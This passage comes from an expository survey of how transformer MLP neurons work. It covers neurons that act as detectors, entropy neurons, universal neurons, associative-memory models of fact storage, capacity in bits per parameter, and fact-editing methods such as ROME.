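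The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, so "associated with France" may describe it slightly better. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't rule out very rare features that also activate it.

The parliamentary transcripts are also part of the Pile, which EleutherAI used to train the Pythia models, so the models may have been trained on this text. Still, one key vector can respond to thousands of different sentences only if their stream vectors have something in common, so it is implausible that the key vector stores individual sentences.

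In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment on a German neuron in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They looked for German trigrams (three-token sequences) that the model predicted well only when this neuron was active. To check that the trigrams themselves mattered, they placed each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens, so the inputs were almost certainly new. Fixing the neuron at its average value on English text more than doubled the loss on the trigrams they kept. They had selected these trigrams for a large effect, so the result doesn't show how often the model depends on the neuron.

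*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a similar test of word meanings in GPT-2. On held-out sentences, the model's next-token probabilities favoured the right sense of words like "bank" 73% of the time. Removing neurons that respond to only one sense lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing neurons that respond to both lowered it by less than one. Both experiments fit the detector account better, since the model can't have stored an answer for each new sentence.

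### Writes that later layers use

Projecting the German neuron's value vector onto the vocabulary shows that it raises the scores of common German tokens and has almost no effect on common English ones. This description is correct but omits much of what the neuron does.

Quirke and colleagues separated the neuron's direct effect on the scores from its indirect effect through later layers. To measure the direct effect, they changed the neuron's activation but kept the outputs of all later layers as they were in the original run. To measure the indirect effect, they restored the neuron and let only the later layers' outputs change. Both effects were large on ordinary German text, but on the trigrams the damage came from the indirect effect. Later neurons detect the start of a German trigram and predict the rest, but only if the German neuron has fired.

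If a neuron adds $m\,v$ to the stream, the input to a later neuron with key $k_j$ changes by

$$m\,(k_j\cdot v),$$

ignoring normalisation and what the layers in between do. Vocabulary projection computes $W_U v$, which doesn't involve $k_j$ at all. So a value vector with an uninformative projection may still switch on hundreds of later neurons. The projection also assumes that the write survives to the end of the network, but a later layer could use the direction and then subtract it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* reports a pattern in 12 models that would allow this. Enrichment neurons, which add more of the direction they detect, dominate the early-middle layers, while later layers tend towards the depletion neurons described in the previous section.

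Some neurons affect attention through what they write to the residual stream. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, often put nearly all their weight on the first token of the text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that for the median head in one GPT-2 medium model, the vectors read from other tokens were on average 19.4 times as long as the one read from the first token. Attending to the first token therefore almost switches the head off. The researchers identified a neuron in layer 4 that increases a layer 5 head's attention to the first token, which shrinks the head's output. This effect depends on how the head computes attention weights, so a list of the tokens whose scores the neuron's value vector raises wouldn't reveal it.

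The model learned to predict the trigrams early in training, at about the same time as the German neuron appeared, but removing the neuron barely affected those predictions at first. They came to depend on it gradually over the rest of training, without improving much. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this dependence reduces interference by stopping the trigram neurons from firing on text in other languages.

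### Neurons that adjust confidence

Entropy neurons change how confident the model is, with little effect on which tokens it favours. One of these, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, had the 15th-largest weight norm in the model, but its value vector's effect on token scores varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. Training penalised large weights, so a neuron with large weights probably does something useful. Gurnee and colleagues found that increasing this neuron's activation spread out the next-token distribution, raising its entropy, and mostly left the correct token's rank unchanged.

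Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how this works in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They computed the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, so anything written along the last dozen or so directions has almost no direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions.

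Their output affects the scores through the final normalisation step, which divides the whole stream vector by its standard deviation before the unembedding. Split the stream vector, after subtracting its mean, into a part r that the unembedding reads and a perpendicular part n that it almost ignores. Leaving out the learned scale and offset, the token scores are approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U\,r}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}.$$

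A longer n increases the denominator but barely changes the numerator, so all the scores shrink by the same factor.

Suppose r has length 3, n is zero, and three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 in the unread directions, the total length rises from 3 to 5, and the scores are multiplied by three-fifths to become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07. The ranking is the same, but the entropy rises from about 0.64 to 1.08 bits.

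If n already has length 4, a neuron can instead make the model more confident by writing the opposite vector, which cancels n. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the second-to-last layer whose value vector pointed nearly opposite to that of the entropy neuron (a cosine similarity of −0.886), and raising its activation lowered the entropy. Raising the entropy neuron's own activation sometimes lowered the entropy too, possibly because n already pointed the other way and the write shortened it.

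Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by fixing neurons at their average activation, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding its denominator constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, holding the denominator constant removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it. The team also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so the mechanism isn't limited to GPT-2.

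The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small seems to limit the damage from confident mistakes. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues tested the neuron on 100-token passages, each repeated immediately. GPT-2 became much more confident during the repeat, and the neuron's activation changed substantially. When they kept the activation from rising above its average from the first copy, entropy during the repeat fell by up to 70%. The activation depends partly on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

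It therefore detects, roughly, that the text is repeating itself, which was true of the passages that Stolfo and colleagues had duplicated artificially. This is good evidence for a detector, while the memory account explains little about a value vector that promotes no token or concept. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) report that entropy neurons play a related role in several models. They suppress copying from the context when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

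Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence by raising or lowering each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Vocabulary projection can reveal these neurons because they act on the scores directly. One of them, in Pythia 410M, moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, where one would expect it to promote them. This suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

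### Neurons that recur across training runs

If detectors reflect regularities in language, models trained from different random starting weights might develop the same ones. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, exceeded 0.5.

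Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found 11.3% in GPT-2 small late in training with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

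Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, changed the model's predictions very little. This result is hard to believe and needs replication.

Recurrence alone isn't evidence for detectors over memories, because the models all trained on the same data and could have memorised the same common items. The inputs that activate universal neurons are better evidence. Some fire at particular positions in the text, after particular tokens, or on grammatical features such as negation and plurals. Others respond to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. A position neuron has no stored item to return, and the grammatical neurons respond to features that also occur in new sentences.

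Universal neurons in later layers usually also have a clear effect on the scores of tokens in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, and a suppression neuron lowers them. A partition neuron raises the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest, for example by separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. Across all the neurons in the five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

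This qualifies Geva and colleagues' earlier finding that MLP layers build predictions mostly by raising scores. Suppression neurons for a group of tokens fire far more often when the next token belongs to that group. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when the group is plausible but uncertain, and that several imperfect neurons, some raising the group's scores and others lowering them, give a better-calibrated estimate than a single neuron would.

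### Why early layers are hardest to read

In early layers, it's often easy to find a pattern that activates a neuron. For example, many universal neurons in the first two layers respond to a single word or part of a word. It's harder to find everything that activates a neuron and to work out what its output is for.

For one neuron in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on the "he" of German words beginning "Schönhe". The neuron also fires on "prime factors" and many other phrases, so it would be a mistake to label it a German word-fragment neuron from its strongest activations alone. Gurnee and colleagues found indirect evidence that neurons responding to many unrelated phrases are concentrated in roughly the first quarter of the layers. To respond to many rare phrases but ignore partial matches, a neuron needs large input weights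 and a large negative offset, like the −1.5 in the phrase example. The product of the two is unusually large in magnitude for neurons in these early layers.

An early neuron's output also passes through more layers before the unembedding, so vocabulary projection leaves out more of its effect. Its immediate effect may be to mark that two tokens form a phrase, which need not resemble any prediction. Early neurons can still matter a lot for the final output. Nandan and colleagues found that removing the universal neurons in the first layer damaged predictions far more than removing those in any deeper layer.

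### Tracing features through several layers

The German circuit involved one known neuron. To trace many features at once, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced MLP layers with transcoders, the sparse networks from the previous section (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). This helps because an interpretable feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

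Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the stream. If feature i fires with strength $a_i$, it changes the input to feature j in a later layer by

$$a_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i).$$

Only the strength depends on the text. Because the dot product stays the same, *DifFRACT* (2026) notes, the connection between two transcoder features is fixed on any path that runs only through MLPs. Paths through attention are more complicated because attention weights change with the input.

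*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with cross-layer transcoders and used them to draw attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to each other and to the output on a given prompt. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it, the procedure replaces every MLP layer with a transcoder plus an error term for whatever the transcoder misses, then holds the attention weights and normalisation denominators constant. This makes all direct effects between features linear, so the procedure can calculate them exactly. But entropy neurons work by changing the final normalisation denominator, so the graph will miss most of their effect.

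Transcoders can also misrepresent how a network computes its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a small network that computes a known logical function, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The output is still correct, and the usual penalty for using many features encourages the shortcut. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models, so a graph that predicts the output well may still show the wrong layers computing it.

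Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing the model's own neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. With about 200 neurons active and the rest held at their average values, the model's output favored the right verb form almost as strongly as usual. The attention layers kept running, so the neurons don't perform the whole task alone.

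The same researchers also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 important neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

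The "say a capital" neuron affects questions with many different answers, so it can't be storing one particular capital. It seems to detect that the answer should be a capital, and the model combines this with information about the state. The fact that Dallas is in Texas is specific to one item and fits the memory account better, so even a single answer probably combines both kinds of computation. However, the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand, and they don't identify such a clear role for most of the 257.

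### What share of neurons fits each account?

These studies don't measure what share of neurons are memories and what share are detectors. The closest figures show how many neurons respond to any clear pattern. In the test of 50 Gemma-2-2B neurons described in the previous section, the annotator for Ye and colleagues judged that 6 responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word, and 8 to broader concepts. That is 28% of the sample, but with so few neurons tested, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%.

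Of 50 transcoder features from the same layer, 16 responded to surface patterns and 11 to concepts. Transcoder features are therefore easier to describe than neurons, mainly because more of them respond to surface patterns. But 66% of all the transcoder's features had no close match among the layer's value vectors, so we can't use the share of interpretable features to estimate the share of interpretable neurons.

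A neuron that detects a surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, fits both accounts, and even a concept neuron could be returning facts about one stored topic. To measure what share of neurons fits each account, researchers would have to sample neurons at random and test each one on items that weren't in the training data.

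## Facts stored across many neurons

The memory and detector accounts both describe an MLP layer one neuron at a time. A third account treats a whole weight matrix as the memory, with each fact stored across many entries that it shares with many other facts. Researchers call such a matrix an associative memory. If trained MLP layers work this way, a model can hold far more facts than it has neurons, but examining neurons one by one will rarely reveal any particular fact.

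### Storing pairs in one matrix

Take N pairs of vectors of width d, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, such as a vector for "France" and a vector for "Paris". A key here is an input that the memory should recognise, whereas a neuron's key vector is a row of $W_{in}$. The outer product $v_i k_i^T$ is a d by d matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th coordinate of $v_i$ times the b-th coordinate of $k_i$. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

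$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^T .$$

To look up a key, we multiply W by it. If every key has length one,

$$W k_j = \sum_i (k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i .$$

The first term is the correct value, and the remaining sum is interference from the other pairs. Perpendicular keys would cause no interference, but at most d keys can be perpendicular to one another. A memory with more than d pairs therefore has to store its keys in superposition.

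Suppose we store 10,000 pairs of random unit vectors in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Two random unit vectors of this width typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude. To decode the result of a lookup, we take its dot product with each of the 10,000 values and pick the highest. The correct value scores

$$1 + \sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Each term in the sum is the product of two small random numbers, with a typical size of 0.001 and an equal chance of being positive or negative. Adding 9,999 such terms gives a total with a spread of about 0.1, so the correct value scores about 1, give or take 0.1. A wrong value scores zero on average, with a spread of about 0.11. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is usually almost four standard deviations above the mean, so the best wrong value scores about 0.4. Recall therefore succeeds even though there are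 ten times as many pairs as dimensions. Under the same normal approximation, the chance that even one of the 10,000 lookups fails is about one in a thousand.

However, the returned vector is a poor copy of the correct value. The interference has a length of about 3.2, while the correct value has a length of 1, so the cosine similarity between the returned vector and the correct value is only about 0.3. The lookup still works because the interference is spread over 1,000 dimensions and adds little to any one score.

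Individual columns of the matrix are even harder to interpret. Column b is the sum of all 10,000 values, each weighted by the b-th coordinate of its key. If $W_{out}$ stored facts like this, each neuron's value vector would mix thousands of values, and its vocabulary projection would usually look meaningless. This could explain why most neurons in Gemma-2-2B had no clear pattern, although there are other possible explanations.

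### Why capacity grows with the number of parameters

The gap between the correct score and a wrong score averages 1, with a spread of about $\sqrt{2N}/d$. For every lookup to succeed, the gap has to stay positive in about $N^2$ comparisons, and the most extreme of $N^2$ normal draws lies about $2\sqrt{\ln N}$ standard deviations from the mean. So we need $2\sqrt{\ln N}\cdot\sqrt{2N}/d < 1$, or

$$N < \frac{d^2}{8\ln N}.$$

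With d = 1,000 the limit is about 13,000 pairs, and with d = 2,000 it is about 46,000. Doubling the width gives the matrix four times as many entries and about 3.5 times the capacity.

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a d by d matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors, if the embeddings are random, but only d pairs if they are perpendicular. They also trained matrices of different sizes, and the largest set that each could learn with at least 99% accuracy followed the predicted scaling.

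Their proof for a single matrix assumes that no two keys share a value. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 keys are athletes who all map to "football". When we look up one of the other keys, each of the 5,000 adds a small random amount to the score for "football". Their total has a spread of about 2.2, while the correct value scores about 1, so the lookup would wrongly return "football" about a third of the time. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can fall to about d when keys share values, and many real facts do share values.

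### From one matrix to an MLP layer

The simplest way to store associations in an MLP layer is to give each item its own neuron. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) constructs such a layer to predict the next token from the current one. Each neuron's key vector is the embedding of one token, and its value vector is the sum of the output vectors of all possible next tokens, each weighted by the logarithm of that token's probability. This construction needs one neuron for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but each MLP layer in GPT-2 medium has only 4,096 neurons.

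A more economical layer uses the nonlinearity to reduce interference. If the layer weighted each value by $(k_i\cdot x)^2$ instead of $k_i\cdot x$, the weight of the correct value would still be 1, but a typical unwanted weight would fall from 0.03 to 0.001. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, approximate this with a gated layer. Each neuron takes the dot products of the input with two random vectors and multiplies them. If φ(x) is the resulting list of neuron activations, the output matrix is

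$$W_{out} = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^T .$$

This is the same sum of outer products as before, with the neuron activations for each key in place of the key itself. Calculating the squares exactly would take about d²/2 neurons. With fewer neurons, the approximation error brings some interference back. For F facts and m neurons, Garcia and colleagues show that the correct score beats every wrong score by at least

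$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{m\,d}},$$

where C is a constant. The number of parameters needed is therefore proportional to F log F.

No method can do much better than this. If each of F facts has one of V possible answers, there are $V^F$ possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes F log₂ V bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to F log V.

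Nichani and colleagues had already come close to this limit with a different MLP construction, but it uses many more parameters than necessary in practice. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes MLPs that store the same facts with 5 to 150 times fewer parameters by compressing the desired outputs into a smaller space and then expanding them again. The best version uses 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, but an MLP trained by gradient descent needs 6 to 10 times fewer than that version. Gradient descent therefore finds more compact solutions than these constructions, and their success doesn't establish that trained layers use the same mechanism.

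Garcia and colleagues also prove that every MLP is exactly equivalent to an associative memory after a correction for how its neurons' activations correlate. This is not strong evidence that MLPs store facts this way, because the equivalence follows from algebra, as does the sum over neurons in the key-value account. It holds even for an MLP with random weights, and the "stored" examples can be any inputs whose activations span the space of neurons.

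A fact-storing MLP inside a transformer also has to tolerate inexact keys, because attention layers add noise to its inputs. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained MLPs into a one-layer transformer. Some MLPs returned every fact correctly when given exact keys, but the transformer could use them reliably only if the correct answer's score exceeded the others by a large enough margin. Dugan and colleagues found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how easily a transformer can use it.

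### Facts in attention layers

Nichani and colleagues also studied a task in which a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", appear at random positions among irrelevant tokens. A one-layer transformer has to predict the answer. They proved that the transformer can answer every question correctly if either its attention layer or its MLP has enough parameters for the number of facts. When the MLP stores the facts, attention picks out the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. The attention layer can instead store the facts in the matrices it uses to copy information.

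In their experiments, the number of facts that trained models learned grew in proportion to total parameters. Extra attention parameters could make up for a smaller MLP, but the attention layer needed a minimum size to find the relevant tokens. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) likewise reports that, in some settings, a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent stores a number of facts proportional to its number of MLP parameters.

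### How training writes outer products

Gradient descent produces sums of outer products automatically. Consider a linear layer y = Wx. The gradient of the loss L with respect to W is the outer product of $\partial L/\partial y$ and x. A training step on one input $x_t$ with learning rate η therefore adds $\delta_t x_t^T$ to the weights, where $\delta_t = -\eta\,\partial L/\partial y$ is the error signal. After T inputs,

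$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t x_t^T, \qquad Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t\cdot x)\,\delta_t .$$

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces this result to work from 1964. The trained layer adds up the error signals from training, each weighted by the similarity between its training input and the new input. In an MLP layer, the formula applies to each matrix separately. For $W_{out}$, the stored keys are lists of neuron activations and the stored values are error signals in the residual stream.

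The values are corrections to the model's predictions rather than copies of the answers. If a layer's output goes directly to the unembedding, the error signal points towards the correct token's vector and away from the average vector of the tokens the model predicted. If the model already predicts the correct token confidently, the error signal is close to zero and the training step barely changes the weights.

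A trained model can't necessarily retrieve every example in the formula. Language models train on billions or trillions of tokens, while each MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has about 4 million entries, so the outer products overlap heavily. Irie and colleagues write that nothing is "forgotten", since every term remains in the sum, but that retrieval limits what the layer can recover. They also note that the decomposition isn't unique. For example, the terms of the matrix's singular value decomposition have the same sum but needn't correspond to individual training examples.

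Exact equality also requires plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with variants of Adam, which scale each weight's update separately, so a step no longer adds a simple outer product. Weight decay, also common, gradually shrinks the older terms.

Models may learn facts in stages. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer and proved that, when there are many more subjects than relations, the layer first learns to answer from the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would give the capital of a random country. Only later does it learn which capital belongs to which country. They observed the same intermediate stage in an ordinary attention layer.

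### Measuring bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much transformers store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person has a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so the amount of information in the dataset can be calculated exactly. For example, there are 300 universities, so learning one person's university takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The attributes, including a random pronoun, come to about 48 bits per person.

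Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's loss to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored, then divided by the number of parameters. GPT-2-style models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the names and attributes of almost 4 million people.

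A model's capacity for useful facts also depends on the rest of its training data. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the models stored 20 times less about facts that appeared 100 times. Adding a special token at the start of the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so there was nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits. They calculated how much the trained model could compress the dataset, counted the bits saved as memorised, and took the maximum over datasets of different sizes. One model with 6.9 million parameters memorised about 25 million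 bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

These two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although the model also has to learn how the biographies phrase them. Morris and colleagues count everything in the data. They also trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences each, so a dataset of 36,000 sequences would have gone through the model more than 50,000 times. Both figures are lower bounds on what the architecture could store, since better training might find better weights.

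Both figures are far below the number of bits the computer uses to store each weight. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits without losing capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Results for models with even less precise weights show how much the definition matters. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models whose main weights take only three values and measured their capacity on synthetic biographies. At 25 million parameters, the final model had 9% of the capacity of a full-precision model, although its perplexity was 1.58 times as high. Capacity rose during training before collapsing.

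But this collapse doesn't mean the model forgot most of its facts. In the collapsed models they examined token by token, the whole increase in loss came from the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict better than chance. Their measure adds up the loss on all the attributes before converting it to bits. If a model has learned 20 bits about each person's attributes and its loss on the month rises by 20 bits, the measured knowledge of attributes falls to zero, even if every other prediction stays the same.

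Nobody knows the total information content of real facts, so researchers rely on test questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on up to 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variance. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance, compared with 41% for the number active for each token. We would expect this if the experts store facts that the model uses only occasionally.

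However, one of Li's filters probably inflates the relationship with size. Li dropped questions that a less capable reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but also real exceptions to the trend.

These capacities would be hard to explain if each neuron stored one fact. The 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium have about 200 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, the MLP layers could hold about 400 million bits, enough for 40 million facts with 1,000 equally likely answers each, or about 400 facts per neuron. This estimate is far above one fact per neuron, although real models train on messier data and probably store much less.

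But the measurements don't show that the facts are in the MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even transformers without MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. To find out where an ordinary model stores facts, researchers have to alter parts of it and measure the effects.

### Knowledge neurons and causal tracing

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons responsible for individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and measured how much this contributed to the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly for many phrasings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average,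 and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

Removing the neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer to 71% of its original value on average. The neurons therefore affect the answer, but most of what the model needs to recall the fact is probably somewhere else.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually made the model miss the answer "Seattle". During the noisy run, they restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the clean run and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Restoring the residual stream in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a large effect. Restoring the MLP outputs there raised the probability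 by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs.

They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of its name. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME, which treats $W_{out}$ in one layer as an associative memory. Let $k_*$ be the neuron activations at the end of the subject, and let $v_*$ be an output that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME replaces $W_{out}$, here called W, with

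$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*},$$

where C is the average of $kk^T$ over the activations k that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change is a single outer product, and the factor $C^{-1}$ steers it away from directions that other inputs use heavily, which limits the side effects.

After almost every edit to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and 96% of edits also worked on paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer still had the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. This is good evidence that one MLP matrix can act as a writable associative memory, but weaker evidence that the original fact was stored there.

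### Does tracing show where facts are stored?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relationship in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, between the layers where causal tracing shows the largest effects and the layers where edits work best. If causal tracing located facts, these layers should match. Some layers were easier to edit than others, whichever fact was involved. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

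A plausible explanation is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact that comes from another. Tracing may still correctly identify which vectors carry the information during a normal run, but a successful edit can't confirm that the information came from the edited weights.

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that knowledge neurons are not specific to factual knowledge. The method for finding them worked about as well for grammar, such as the agreement between "these" and a plural noun, as it did for facts. Changing these neurons often didn't alter the model's top-ranked answer, and ROME's edits frequently didn't carry over to synonyms or to the reverse of the edited statement. The paper concludes that the weights store complicated patterns of expression that don't amount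 to knowledge.

We'd expect an associative memory to fail at reversing facts. The outer product $v k^T$ returns v when the input is k, but it doesn't generally return k when the input is v. A model that stores "France → Paris" in this way needs another association for "Paris → France". This failure is a reason not to call what MLP layers store knowledge in a strong sense, but it is compatible with the claim that they store one-way associations.

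Editing is more reliable if researchers know in advance where the facts are. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to read facts about books and their authors from a separate, frozen MLP. They then replaced that MLP with one that stored a revised set of facts, without changing the rest of the model. With 10% of the facts edited, the new model scored 0.999 on a measure that combined whether the edits worked, whether they applied to paraphrases, and whether other facts stayed the same. AlphaEdit, the strongest of the methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.550. The swap raised perplexity on the rest of the text by only 2%. But nobody can make the same swap in an ordinary language model, because its MLP layers also do other things.

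### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain completely, down to the individual neurons, how a model looks up a fact. They used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and about 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or football) it could correctly fill in at the end of a sentence. They chose this task because names rarely reveal a person's sport, so the model must have memorised the answers.

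They could identify the main stages. The first layers combine the tokens of the name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the result into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers move this information to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. This narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons.

The researchers couldn't explain how these neurons produce the right sport for each name. Some neurons fired more for athletes in one sport, but they also responded to unrelated things, and no small group accounted for the whole result. The researchers suggested that a lookup of arbitrary facts may have no meaningful intermediate steps. When a model adds two numbers, carrying a digit can be one such step, but no general rule leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball.

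The problem is also hard because the facts are tiny compared with the layers' capacity. Choosing one of three sports takes at most 1.6 bits, so the 1,500 facts together contain at most about 2,400 bits. The five layers have about 260 million weights and could hold hundreds of millions of bits at the rates measured on synthetic data. If the layers store facts as an associative memory does, the facts about athletes take up a tiny share of matrices that also hold many other associations, and each neuron contributes little to any one answer. The failure to find a neuron-level explanation fits this account but doesn't prove it, because a different analysis might find simpler structure.

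### Separate memory tables

Some newer models have a separate component for lookup. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues replaced some MLP layers with large tables of trainable keys and values. The model compares its current vector with the keys and reads only the few entries that match best, so a larger table adds storage but little computation. These models outperformed ordinary ones trained with more than twice the computation, and the gains were largest on factual questions.

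In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe Engram, a module that calculates, directly from the last few tokens, which rows of a table to read. It always reads the same rows for the same phrase. At 27 billion parameters, a model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher than a mixture-of-experts model of the same size and compute on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that with the table, the early layers don't have to reconstruct common phrases, which leaves more of the network's depth for other work.

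## Whether trained weights have power-law spectra

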